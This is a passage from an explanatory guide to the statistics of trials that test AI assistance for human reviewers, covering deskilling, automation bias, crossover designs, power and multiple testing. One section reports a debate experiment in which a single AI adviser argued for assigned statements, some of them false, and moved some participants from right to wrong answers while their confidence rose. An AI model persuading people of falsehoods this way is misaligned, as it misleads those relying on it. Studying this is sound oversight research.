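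Across all findings combined, the AI's effect on a radiologist's error ranged from a 1.3-point increase to a 1.4-point decrease. Errors without help ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so these effects were large enough to change how radiologists ranked. The range was wider for judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, from an 8.9-point increase in error to a 5.6-point decrease.

Raw differences like these exaggerate how much people really vary, so Yu and colleagues pulled each radiologist's estimate toward the group average, and pulled harder when the estimate was noisy. The company's trial shows why this matters. Suppose an engineer finds one of four bugs alone and all four with the assistant, an apparent gain of 75 points. The share of the gap from the average that the company should believe is

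variance of real gains / (variance of real gains + variance from luck)

With the assumed figures, this fraction is 100/(100 + 1,250), or about 7%. The engineer's estimated gain is then 12.5 + 0.07 × 62.5, or about 17 points, which is hardly different from anyone else's.

After this adjustment, the half of the radiologists who benefited most improved by 0.47 points on average, while the other half got worse by 0.36. Yu and colleagues then tried to predict each radiologist's half from years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools. The group predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and the group predicted to gain less improved by 0.09. Each figure has a margin of about 0.3 points either way, so these factors could still matter a little, but they are a poor way to choose who gets the assistant.

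Radiologists' unassisted skill was no better a predictor of how much they gained from the AI. A radiologist who does badly on the unassisted cases by chance will probably do better on the assisted ones even if the AI is useless, so regression to the mean makes weak readers seem to gain most. Yu and colleagues avoided this by measuring skill on one set of cases and the gain on another, and the strong relationship they had found without this precaution was no longer significant. The company would need to do the same before concluding that its weakest engineers need the assistant most.

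Findings about reviewers' experience differ between studies. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, correct diagnoses rose from 181 to 188 out of 240 with an AI assistant, and inexperienced radiologists gained most. But the overall rise could be due to chance, and everyone worked without the AI first, so practice may explain some of it.

The AI's accuracy on the case did predict the effect of its help in Yu and colleagues' study. The help reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points when the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the specialists' average, but increased it by 17 points when the prediction was off by more than 80. Such large mistakes were rare, but they show that the effect of help can vary much more among items than among people. The researchers caution that cases the AI gets badly wrong may be unusual in other ways too.

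### Adding reviewers or adding items

The variance formula shows what the company would gain from a larger trial. All the designs below keep every engineer and every bug in both arms equally:

| Reviews of buggy code | Engineers | Bugs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 24 | 24 | 7.2 points |
| 192 | 48 | 24 | 7.1 points |
| 192 | 24 | 48 | 6.6 points |
| 192 | 24 | 96 | 6.3 points |
| 384 | 24 | 24 | 6.1 points |
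| 384 | 48 | 24 | 5.9 points |
| 384 | 24 | 48 | 5.3 points |

Using more bugs improves precision most, because the benefit of assistance is assumed to vary twice as much among bugs as among engineers. Spreading the same 192 reviews over 96 bugs, with one assisted and one unassisted review of each, improves precision without taking more of the engineers' time on buggy code. Using 192 bugs with a single review each would raise the standard error again, to 7.1 points, because each bug would be in only one arm and its difficulty would no longer cancel out of the comparison.

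*Power, Dominance, and Constraint*, a paper on the design of psychology experiments, recommends adding people rather than trials. In the table, this holds when the extra reviews are of the same bugs, since doubling the engineers gives 5.9 points and doubling each engineer's reviews gives 6.1. Here, adding new bugs is better than either.

Adding reviewers is the better choice if reviewers respond to help very differently, as judges did when a consultant argued for a wrong answer, or if each reviewer has to stay in one arm. It also makes sense when the trial has far fewer reviewers than items, since Judd and colleagues suggest increasing the smaller sample if people and items vary by similar amounts. Items can also be harder to get than reviewers. Bugs are fairly easy to plant, but a medical case may need several specialists to agree on the reference answer.

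If reviewers can't each cover a large set of items, Judd and colleagues suggest dividing both the reviewers and the items into groups. The company could have three groups of eight engineers, each with its own 24 bugs, so that the trial covered 72 bugs while every engineer still reviewed only eight bugs. An easier way to reduce the standard error is to use similar bugs, such as loops that stop too early, but the estimate of how much the assistant helps would then apply only to bugs of that kind.

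## Learning, growing reliance and loss of skill during a trial

The mixed model treats each engineer's skill and gain from the assistant as constant throughout the trial, but in practice both change. In the invented trial, each engineer does assisted and unassisted reviews in a mixed order, so one review can affect later ones in both arms.

### How reviewers change

The most familiar change is that reviewers improve with practice. An engineer's tenth review of a billing program usually goes better than the first because the engineer knows the code by then. If the order of assisted and unassisted reviews is random, practice helps both arms about equally and the difference between them stays the same. If everyone did the unassisted reviews first, the gains from practice would look like an effect of the assistant.

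Engineers also have to learn to use the assistant. They might discover that its warnings about permissions are usually right and its warnings about naming aren't worth reading. Until then, their assisted reviews may be slow and confused. A short trial includes these early reviews in the average, so it understates how much the assistant will help once engineers know how to use it.

Over time, engineers may come to rely on an assistant too much or too little. An engineer who finds it right ten times in a row may stop checking it, and then approve a bug it misses the eleventh time. An engineer who sees a run of false warnings may develop alert fatigue, stop reading the warnings and overlook a correct one. Either habit can make assisted reviews worse as the trial goes on. A trial in which engineers get help on only half of their reviews will show only part of this decline.

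Loss of unaided skill affects the unassisted arm. If engineers get out of the habit of tracing loops themselves, their unassisted reviews get worse, and the gap between the arms widens even though the assistant isn't helping anyone find more bugs than before.

### Four effects of repeated help

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects that separate these changes. Let *Y*ₜ(past, now) be the average result on review *t*, where "past" is whether reviewers had help on all or none of their earlier reviews, and "now" is whether they have help on this one.

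Global effect: τₜ = *Y*ₜ(help, help) − *Y*ₜ(none, none)

Immediate effect: δₜ = *Y*ₜ(none, help) − *Y*ₜ(none, none)

Habituation effect: Δₜ = *Y*ₜ(help, help) − *Y*ₜ(none, help)

Skilling effect: λₜ = *Y*ₜ(help, none) − *Y*ₜ(none, none)

The global effect is what a company gets by switching from no help to constant help. The immediate effect is what help does for someone who has never had it before, and the habituation effect is what changes once they are used to it. Adding these two makes *Y*ₜ(none, help) cancel, so

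τₜ = δₜ + Δₜ

The skilling effect measures what earlier help does to unaided work. A negative value means deskilling.

Suppose the company's engineers would have the following recall after some months of work. These numbers are also invented, and are separate from the trial's results.

| Earlier reviews | This review | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No help | No help | 50% |
| No help | Help | 60% |
| Help | Help | 48% |
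| Help | No help | 44% |

Help adds 10 points at first use, but habituation takes away 12, so the global effect is a loss of 2 points. The skilling effect is a loss of 6. If the company compared assisted and unassisted reviews by engineers who were used to the assistant, it would find 48% with the assistant and 44% without, and conclude that the assistant adds 4 points. That is accurate for those engineers, but they would have done better if they had never had the assistant.

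If help is harmful at first and habituation is positive, Wang and Baiocchi recommend realistic training before people use the tool on real decisions, or an interface that is easier to learn. If help is useful at first and the benefit fades, they suggest refresher training or offering help only on cases where people need it. These patterns don't explain why a benefit fades, so they recommend interviews to find out. The company could also split its results by whether the advice was right. Over-reliance would lower recall where the assistant was wrong, while neglect of its advice would lower recall where it was right.

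A change in the global effect over time can have another cause. Since nobody is habituated at the first review,

τₜ − τ₁ = (δₜ − δ₁) + Δₜ

The term in brackets is the change in the effect of assistance on engineers who are new to it. That effect might shrink because engineers have become better at the job and need less help, or because the code has changed. Without separate estimates, the company could mistake the smaller effect for over-reliance.

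Few trials examine whether the effect of algorithmic help changes with repeated use or carries over after the help ends. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of such help, from a search covering January 2023 to June 2026. Only 51 examined either question, although at least some people in all 274 used the algorithm more than once. The count is approximate because an AI tool searched for and screened the trials and extracted the data, which a researcher then corrected.

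### Randomising each review

In 52 of those trials, the experimenters randomised individual decisions, as the invented company does. This design gives precise estimates, but every participant gets the same moderate exposure to the assistance.

In the table above, suppose both losses grow in proportion to the share of earlier reviews done with help. Engineers who get help half the time then suffer half of each loss. Their assisted recall settles at 54% and their unassisted recall at 47%, so the trial shows a gain of 7 points. But constant help would lower their recall by 2 points compared with no help. More reviews would make the trial's estimate more precise without correcting this error, because neither arm contains engineers who always get help or engineers who never do.

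The bias can also go the other way. Wang and Baiocchi model growing automation bias as a rising chance that people accept the algorithm's recommendation on a yes-or-no decision. If the algorithm is right 80% of the time, every disagreement that turns into agreement has an 80% chance of being correct instead of 20%. A 20-point rise in agreement therefore raises accuracy by 12 points. A long trial with help on half of the decisions would capture 6 of those points and miss the rest. In general, for a share *p* of decisions with help, an algorithm that is right with probability μ, and a rise in agreement of β under constant help, the bias in a long trial is

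bias = −(1 − *p*)(2μ − 1)β

This model assumes that people are equally likely to accept good and bad advice. Reviewers who have information the assistant lacks would lose some of that advantage by agreeing with it more often, and the trial could then overstate the benefit of constant help.

In the alert fatigue model, people trust the algorithm less each time they see it make a mistake, and the trial overstates the long-run effect. For algorithms better than chance, this bias is largest when the algorithm is right 75% of the time. A more accurate algorithm causes less fatigue, and ignoring a less accurate one does less harm. In a third model, people gradually learn when to trust the algorithm, and the trial understates the benefit because they get less practice than they would if they always had its help.

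Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that experimenters partly create the behaviour they measure. They consider how three of the experimenter's choices might affect a judge's willingness to follow an algorithm. Showing the algorithm's predictions in more cases could make the judge rely on it more. A lower threshold for calling people high-risk could make the judge rely on it less, because it produces more warnings than the judge can act on. A less accurate algorithm could also reduce reliance if the judge sees its mistakes.

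Suppose two identical judges would each demand cash bail in 25 more cases per hundred if they always followed an algorithm. When they disagree with it, they defer to it 50% of the time if they see it on half of their cases and 70% of the time if they see it on all of them. An experiment that randomises cases within each judge will show an effect of 12.5 percentage points. An experiment that gives one judge the algorithm on every case and the other none will show 17.5. Both experiments provide the algorithm on the same number of cases and both results are correct, but only the larger one describes what would happen if the court adopted the algorithm for every case. If judges instead tire of the algorithm's warnings and defer less as they see more of them, randomising cases gives the larger effect.

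Raji and Liu applied such rules to simulated judges, using data from the Dane County bail experiment. Changing how they distributed the algorithm among judges altered the estimated effect by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The simulations show how much such behaviour could distort the estimate, but not that the real judge behaved this way. An earlier analysis of the experiment had tested whether help on one case affected decisions on others, and found no sign of it. But the test reshuffled the order of the cases and kept the share of cases with help fixed. If a judge responds to the overall share, reshuffling changes almost nothing, so the test would miss the effect.

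### Randomising people, and crossing over

The simplest remedy is to give each person help on everything or on nothing. This parallel design, which 124 of the 274 trials used, estimates the global effect without bias from past exposure. However, it is less precise, and would raise the invented trial's standard error from 7.2 to 9.5 points, as calculated earlier. It also gives no separate estimate of habituation or skill loss.

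In a crossover trial, each reviewer works for one period with help and one without, often separated by a break called a washout. Half of the reviewers should start with help. Suppose help adds 10 points to a reviewer's score and practice adds 6 points in the second period. Reviewers who start with help will score 4 points higher with help than without, and those who finish with help will score 16 points higher. The average of the two differences is 10, the true effect of help.

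Carryover spoils this balance. Suppose engineers who start with help are 8 points worse in their later unaided period because they have lost the habit of checking for themselves. Their difference is then 12 points instead of 4, and the average rises to 14, so the estimate includes half of the carryover. Comparing only the first periods avoids the problem but reduces the study to a parallel trial with half the data.

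A break gives people time to forget the items and perhaps to lose bad habits, but it doesn't undo practice. In *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026), for example, 81 orthopaedic physicians judged cases alone, waited a month, and then judged the same cases with an AI system's output. Average scores for the three experience levels ranged from 56.2% to 65.4% without the output and from 72.7% to 76.0% with it. Practice probably doesn't explain all of such a large gain, but because the AI output always came second, the design can't separate its effect from that of practice.

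Some experimenters skip the break and ask for a judgment on the same item just before and after help, as Recchia and colleagues did. This removes all variation among items from the comparison and shows exactly which verdicts people changed. The extra time to think can improve the second answer, so a control group should take a second look unaided. People who know that help is coming may also put less effort into the first answer, which would exaggerate the gain from help.

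### Staggered starts and stops

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to estimate all four effects. Some people always have help, some never do, some start without it and get it at different times, and the rest start with it and lose it at different times. The final column below shows how their formula would allocate the company's 24 engineers, after rounding. The formula minimises the worst-case total error across the four effects.

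| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Help | Help | Help | 5 |
| Never | None | None | None | 5 |
| Starts in period 2 | None | Help | Help | 4 |
| Starts in period 3 | None | None | Help | 4 |
| Stops in period 2 | Help | None | None | 3 |
| Stops in period 3 | Help | Help | None | 3 |

In period 3, the global effect is the "always" group's outcome minus the "never" group's. The immediate effect is the outcome for engineers who have just started using the assistant minus the "never" group's, and habituation is the "always" group's outcome minus that of engineers who have just started. The skilling effect is the outcome for engineers who have just lost the assistant minus the "never" group's. Each comparison is between people working in the same period, so general practice and changes in the code affect both groups.

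However, each comparison uses only a few of the people. If every engineer reviews the same three buggy changes in period 3, the estimate of the skilling effect compares three people with five. With the standard deviations assumed earlier, its standard error is about 20 points, which is too large for the estimate to be useful.

Wang and Baiocchi simulated when the wedge gives a more accurate estimate of the average global effect than randomising each decision, counting both bias and chance error:

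| Change in agreement under constant help | People needed if automation bias grows | People needed if people learn when to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | About 3,678 | About 1,247 |
| 10 points | About 833 | About 260 |
| 20 points | About 175 | Wedge better at every size tested |

With alert fatigue, the wedge was better only for the strongest effect tested, and only with more than about 5,827 people, while the median trial in the review had 89. For most experiments of ordinary size, a biased estimate would therefore be closer to the truth on average than an unbiased one from a wedge. The wedge is still the better choice for studying habituation or lost skill, which randomising each decision can't separate without further assumptions.

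The stepped-wedge design also requires that participants don't influence one another. Engineers who share an office will talk about the assistant, and those without it may copy its way of working or form an opinion of it from what they hear. The researchers suggest randomising whole sites where this is likely, which requires even more participants.

### Does unaided skill really fall?

The best randomised evidence comes from short tasks. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants GPT-5 for a series of problems and then removed it without warning. The others worked alone throughout. All of them finished with the same three problems, unaided:

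| Share of final problems solved | Never had AI | Had just lost AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 74% | 57% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 77% | 71% |
| Reading comprehension | 89% | 76% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying the AI's answers. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people working alone and only 6 of the 191 with AI. The other two experiments tested participants before the AI became available, so their gaps of 6 and 13 points are more reliable.

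These are estimates of the skilling effect after about 15 minutes. They may reflect missed practice more than lost ability, since the people working alone had solved all the earlier problems themselves. Those who lost the AI also skipped more problems, which suggests they were trying less hard, though the difference was significant in only two of the three experiments. Liu and colleagues tested them immediately, so the effect might disappear within hours. Even a brief effect would matter in a trial where people switch between arms all day.

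The best-known evidence on professionals at work comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. The main outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

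| Examinations | Number | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) after the AI was introduced. From then on, the AI was randomly switched on or off by examination date. A trial using only those months would show detection about 3 points higher with the AI on than off, although detection with the AI was about 3 points lower than before it was introduced. Both smaller differences could be due to chance, but they match the pattern in the invented recall table, where lost skill made a harmful assistant look useful.

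Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, because doctors who use it may become worse at unaided examinations. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this depends on whether the doctors doing the unaided examinations in those trials had also been using AI, which someone would have to check trial by trial.

The study measured the fall by comparing different months, without randomisation. Poland suspended its screening programme during the study, and the centres filled the free appointments from their waiting lists, nearly doubling the number of examinations. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged, but patients may have differed in unrecorded ways. The researchers also had no record of how long doctors spent looking, and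 busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, which could be partly regression to the mean.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that two other measures did not fall significantly, and argues that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The number of adenomas per examination is weak evidence against such a loss, because it fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main outcome, and is a noisier measure. The number of advanced adenomas is stronger evidence because it didn't fall at all, though these growths are rare.

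The later study *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no significant change in unaided results after a period with AI, for either experienced or less experienced doctors. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after that period. Among experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% after. Among less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%.

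Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations while still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any loss of skill might have worn off. Practice could also have hidden a loss in Norway, because the less experienced doctors' last phase came about 17 months after their first. The same problem affects a three-year study of 53 doctors described in *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). When working without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving and the others showed no significant change, but nobody knows how much they would have improved if AI had never been introduced.

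### What the company can do

Each engineer in the invented trial uses the assistant for only about three hours, so the company can't learn much about habits that take months to form. It could at least keep early learning out of the result by having engineers practise before the trial on changes with known bugs, some with the assistant and some without, until their recall and speed stop improving. The company should set the rule for ending practice in advance. The trial will then estimate the effect on trained engineers, which is the wrong estimand if the company doesn't plan to train people when it introduces the assistant.

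Each engineer's order should also be balanced. Half of the engineers could do four reviews with help, eight without and four with, while the other half do four without, eight with and four without. If practice improves performance by the same amount with each review, its effect cancels out of each engineer's comparison, because the first four and last four reviews have the same average position in the sequence as the middle eight. If most of the improvement comes early, the effect still cancels when the two halves of the group are averaged.

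The company should plan to report the difference between the arms separately for the first and second halves of the trial. This can detect only large changes, because with 48 reviews of buggy code per arm in each half, the change in the assistant's effect has a standard error of about 14 points, even if all the reviews are independent.

Measuring lost skill requires a test without the assistant and a comparison group that has never had it. If the company decides to buy the assistant, it could give it to 12 randomly chosen engineers now and to the other 12 six months later. Just before the second group gets it, all 24 would review the same eight buggy changes, mixed with clean ones, unaided. Both groups would have had the same six months of experience, so the difference in recall would estimate the assistant's effect on unaided skill. The standard error would be about 9 points, so the comparison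 could detect a collapse in unaided reviewing but not a loss of the size seen in Poland.

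## What small samples can and cannot show

Practice sessions and a balanced order of reviews would make the company's trial fairer without enlarging its sample. Assisted engineers found 60 of 96 bugs and unassisted engineers found 48, a gain of 12.5 percentage points. If the reviews were all independent, the standard error would be 7.1 points and the 95% interval would run from about −1 to 26. The assistant may therefore have had no effect on recall, or it may have raised it by about half.

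### The chance of detecting an effect

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05. The *p*-value is the chance of getting a difference at least this large if assistance has no effect. The gain in recall has a *p*-value of 0.08.

Power is the chance that a trial will give a significant result when the true effect has a given size. If the assistant's true gain is 12.5 points, the estimate will vary around that figure from trial to trial and will exceed the roughly 14 points needed for significance (1.96 × 7.1) only 42% of the time. The company was therefore more likely than not to get an inconclusive result, even if the assistant is exactly as good as estimated.

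For two arms of equal size with recall *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual sample-size formula is

reviews per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from a power of 80%, the conventional target. Detecting a difference between recall of 50% and 62.5% would take about 243 reviews of buggy code per arm, two and a half times what the company had. Detecting a gain of 5 points would take about 1,560 per arm.

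These figures ignore clustering. Detecting a 12.5-point gain with 80% power requires a standard error of 4.5 points. With the variation among engineers and bugs assumed earlier, a study of 24 engineers and 24 bugs could never reach that power, because its standard error cannot fall below 4.6 points. With 96 bugs, the same engineers would need about 265 reviews of buggy code per arm.

### Errors of sign and size

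A significant result from a small trial is also likely to overstate the effect. If the assistant's true gain were 5 points, an estimate would have to be about 14 points or more, almost three times the true gain, to reach significance.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, give two measures of this problem. The Type S error rate is the share of significant estimates that have the wrong sign. The exaggeration ratio, or expected Type M error, is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. To calculate them, one assumes a true effect, imagines repeating the same trial many times, and looks only at the significant results. For the invented trial, this gives:

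| True gain in recall | Chance of a significant result | Significant results with the wrong sign | Average size of significant estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6% | 21% | 17 points |
| 5 points | 11% | 4% | 17 points |
| 12.5 points | 42% | Almost none | 19 points |
| 20 points | 80% | Almost none | 22 points |

The last column barely changes. If the result is significant, the company should expect to see a gain of about 17 points whether the assistant's true gain is 2 points or 5, and a result of that size would not be surprising if the true gain were 12.5.

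The true effect used in this calculation has to come from outside the trial, because the trial's own estimate may be exaggerated. Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for everyone else (*p* = 0.015). Other research on the sex of babies usually finds differences of about 1 percentage point. If the true difference were 1 point, a statistically significant estimate from a survey of this size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would be eight times too large on average.

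Statisticians disagree about how useful these measures are. In *More on my paper with John Carlin*, Gelman (2016) wrote that he would not typically use them himself because he doesn't want to summarise results by statistical significance at all. This surprised Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, because the original paper recommends calculating them both before and after collecting data. In *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, Lakens et al. (2026) prefer to report the critical effect size, which is the smallest estimate that would have been significant, or to correct the estimate for the bias. They also recommend testing whether an effect exceeds some minimum worth caring about, rather than zero.

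The company's critical effect size is 14 points. This number is easy to publish, and readers can see from it that a modest observed gain would not have been statistically significant in the trial. The table also shows how misleading a significant result would be, but only if people can agree on a plausible true gain.

### Debate against a single adviser

Carro and colleagues ran one of the larger recent experiments on human oversight, with 507 human judgments under five protocols. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Participants chose a statement from each pair and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the debate protocol, they next read an argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. In the single-adviser protocol, they questioned one copy, which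 defended whichever statement the researchers had assigned it. Everyone then chose again.

| | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right before help | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right after help | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| *p*-value of the change, corrected for multiple tests | 0.028 | 1.0 |

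The researchers conclude that debate improves accuracy and a single adviser does not, but a significant change with one protocol and a non-significant change with the other don't establish that debate is better. Suppose one protocol raised accuracy by 10 points and another by 7, each with a standard error of 4.5 points. Only the 10-point gain would be significant, yet the 3-point difference between them could easily be due to chance.

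The protocols have to be compared directly with each other. After receiving help, debate judges were 9 points more accurate than people with the single adviser, with a 95% interval from −6 to 24. A comparison of this size has 80% power only if the true gap is at least about 21 points. Carro and colleagues report a direct test of two versions of debate against each other, but not of debate against the single adviser.

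Comparing changes instead of final scores makes debate look better. Its judges gained 16 points while the others lost 2.5, a difference of 19 points with an interval from about 2 to 36. The two comparisons disagree because the debate judges started 10 points lower. Comparing final scores makes no adjustment for that gap, and comparing changes subtracts all of it, which is right only if the whole gap would have lasted without help. Analysis of covariance is a compromise that adjusts final answers according to how well first answers predict them. It gives a difference of about 12 points, with an interval from −2 to 26. Debate probably did better, but this experiment is too small to be sure.

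The groups may also have differed from the start. Carro and colleagues describe assigning people at random to subtopics, but not to protocols. Average pay was £11.48 an hour in the single-adviser group and £16.93 in the debate group, which suggests that they recruited the groups separately.

Regression to the mean could account for part of debate's gain. Random guessing gets half of two-choice questions right on average, so a group that starts at 41% will drift toward 50% if some of its members change their minds at random. In the debate group, 23 people switched. If they had switched without regard to the truth, about 13 or 14 of them would have moved from wrong to right and 9 or 10 the other way, because more people began wrong. Accuracy would have risen by about 4 points. In fact, 19 moved from wrong to right and 4 the other way, so the debates probably did help. But most of the gain came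 from the 45 participants who started with a false belief about the general topic, and they went from 20% right to 44%, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing.

A group that answered twice without help would show how often people switch on their own. Carro and colleagues asked everyone for a first answer instead of recruiting a separate unaided group, which let them distinguish what people already knew from what they learned and count switches in both directions. They also balanced the numbers who started from true and false general beliefs, and gave each person only one debate so that earlier debates couldn't influence later ones. First answers are useful for these purposes, but they don't replace a group that answers twice without help.

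Some of their other results are clearer. Confidence among people who questioned the single adviser rose from 57 to 73 on the 100-point scale, while their accuracy fell slightly. Discussion among people after a debate also raised confidence without improving accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Accuracy rose most for majority votes among three people who had seen the same debate, from 43.1% to 62.5%, or to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. However, the researchers formed these groups afterwards from people in the other conditions, so the votes do not independently confirm that debate works.

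### Eight files, 24 runs

An experiment that tests the same few items repeatedly can look bigger than it is. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared several ways of having AI models review code. Each version of the system reviewed eight files three times, and each file had a planted bug. A version that made one pass found the bug in 14 of its 24 runs, and a version that made a second pass found it in 22. Fisher's exact test gives *p* = 0.017, but it treats the 24 runs as independent even though they cover only eight files.

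The runs were far from independent. In 21 of the 32 combinations of file and version, all three runs found the bug or all three missed it. Kwon therefore repeated the analysis with the file as the unit. The two-pass version did better on five files and equally well on the other three. If the versions were equally good, each of those five differences would have been just as likely to go the other way. Only two of the 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of directions are as extreme as the actual result (all five in favour of one version or all five in favour of the other), so the *p*-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

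Kwon used this permutation test, which takes the size of each difference into account, and a sign test, which counts only which version did better on each file. Both give 0.0625 here. When only five files differ, neither test can go any lower, however large the differences are:

smallest two-sided *p*-value = 2 × (½)^(number of files that differ)

Six files that all favour the same version would give a p-value of 0.031. Kwon calculates that an experiment needs 12 files for 80% power if one version wins on 60% of them and ties on the rest, and 25 files if it wins on 30% and ties on the rest. Running the same eight files more often would add little.

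Chance differences between runs were also large compared with the effect. Two versions that began with identical instructions found 15 and 20 bugs on their first passes. In the comparison of 22 bugs with 14, the second pass contributed only two of the eight extra finds, and the other six came from a better first pass.

### Zero counts and too few clusters

Suppose assisted engineers review 60 changes with serious bugs and miss none. A miss rate of up to about 5% is still compatible with this result, because engineers who miss 5% of serious bugs would have a perfect record in 60 independent reviews about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). The usual formula for the standard error doesn't work here, because it gives √(0 × 1/60) = 0, which would mean the company can be certain that the engineers never miss a serious bug. In general, after *n* trials without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on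 the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

Confidence intervals from small samples can be too narrow, and zero failures are an extreme case. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated AI tests of different sizes. With 100 questions, 95% intervals from the usual formula contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. If 15 reviews are all correct, every bootstrap resample is all correct, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Yet reviewers with a true accuracy of 95% would get all 15 right 46% of the time.

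Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian interval for simple proportions. With no misses in 60 items, Wilson's interval runs from 0% to 6%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items, and built software that reports no statistics for fewer than 15.

Neither interval corrects for clustering. One of Kwon's two-pass versions made 178 claims, and no errors were found in them. The 3/*n* rule would put its error rate below 2%, but Kwon declines to use such a limit because claims about the same file are related.

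When results are clustered, the sample size that matters is the number of clusters. With five reviewers, as in each of Bowman and colleagues' two tasks, the bootstrap slightly underestimates how much reviewers vary and doesn't account for the uncertainty in that estimate. If reviewers' scores follow a normal curve, a 95% bootstrap interval based on five reviewers contains the true average only about 85% of the time. One remedy is to replace the normal multiplier of 1.96 with one from the *t* distribution, which is 2.78 for five reviewers, 2.36 for eight and 2.07 for 24. With the company's 24 engineers, the correction is minor. Permutation tests like Kwon's are another good choice because they don't assume a normal curve.

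### Many measures and repeated looks

The company could compare its two arms on recall, false alarms, correct verdicts, time, win rate, calibration and cost, and then repeat every comparison for severe bugs or junior engineers. If the assistant had no effect, ten independent tests at the 5% level would still give at least one significant result about 40% of the time. These measures are correlated, so the actual rate would be lower, but if the company reports only its best result, that result will often be due to chance.

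The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies every *p*-value by the number of tests. Holm's method, which is never less powerful, multiplies the smallest *p*-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and doesn't let any corrected value fall below the one before it. Kwon made four comparisons, and the smallest uncorrected *p*-values were 0.017 and 0.019. Holm's method raises both to 0.068, so neither would have been significant even if the runs had been independent.

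In Carro and colleagues' experiment, an exact test of the 19-to-4 split gives *p* = 0.003 before correction, so the result could remain significant after correction for many other tests. In the invented trial, the increase in false alarms has a *p*-value of about 0.025. Correcting for three tests (recall, false alarms and correct verdicts) raises it to about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The company would do better to choose one main measure before the trial and treat the others as exploratory.

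Checking the results as they come in also raises the chance of a false positive. If assistance makes no difference, a company that tests for one after each fifth of the reviews and stops as soon as *p* falls below 0.05 will declare a difference about 14% of the time. The company can look early if it plans to use a stricter threshold. With five equally spaced looks, requiring *p* below about 0.016 at each one keeps the overall rate of false positives at 5%. Trials that stop early for a good result still tend to overestimate the benefit, because they stop when the estimate is unusually high.

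### Showing that help does no harm

The company often doesn't need the assistant to improve accuracy, and may be happy to save six minutes a review as long as accuracy doesn't fall. A non-significant difference can't show that it hasn't fallen, because a small enough trial will miss almost any difference. In the invented trial, both arms gave 132 correct verdicts out of 192, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −9 to 9 percentage points.

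Carro and colleagues mistake a non-significant difference for evidence of no difference when they compare two versions of debate. In one, people answered the question that was debated, and in the other, they answered a different question on the same general topic. Final accuracy was almost the same (57.6% and 58.4%), which they take as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. But the interval for the difference runs from −15 to 13 points, so the carry-over could be much weaker or stronger than it looks. The 58.4% accuracy was also not significantly better than guessing. Kwon is more careful with a similar result. Hiding the other reviewer's findings during the second pass made no significant difference (22 bugs found against 18), but Kwon explicitly avoids concluding that it had no effect.

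To claim "no worse", researchers use a non-inferiority test. Before the trial, they set a margin, the largest loss they would accept, and afterwards they claim non-inferiority only if the whole 95% interval is better than that margin. An equivalence test sets a margin in both directions. With a margin of 5 points, the invented trial gives mixed results:

| Measure | Change with assistance | 95% interval | No more than 5 points worse? |
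|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | +12.5 points | −1 to 26 | Yes |
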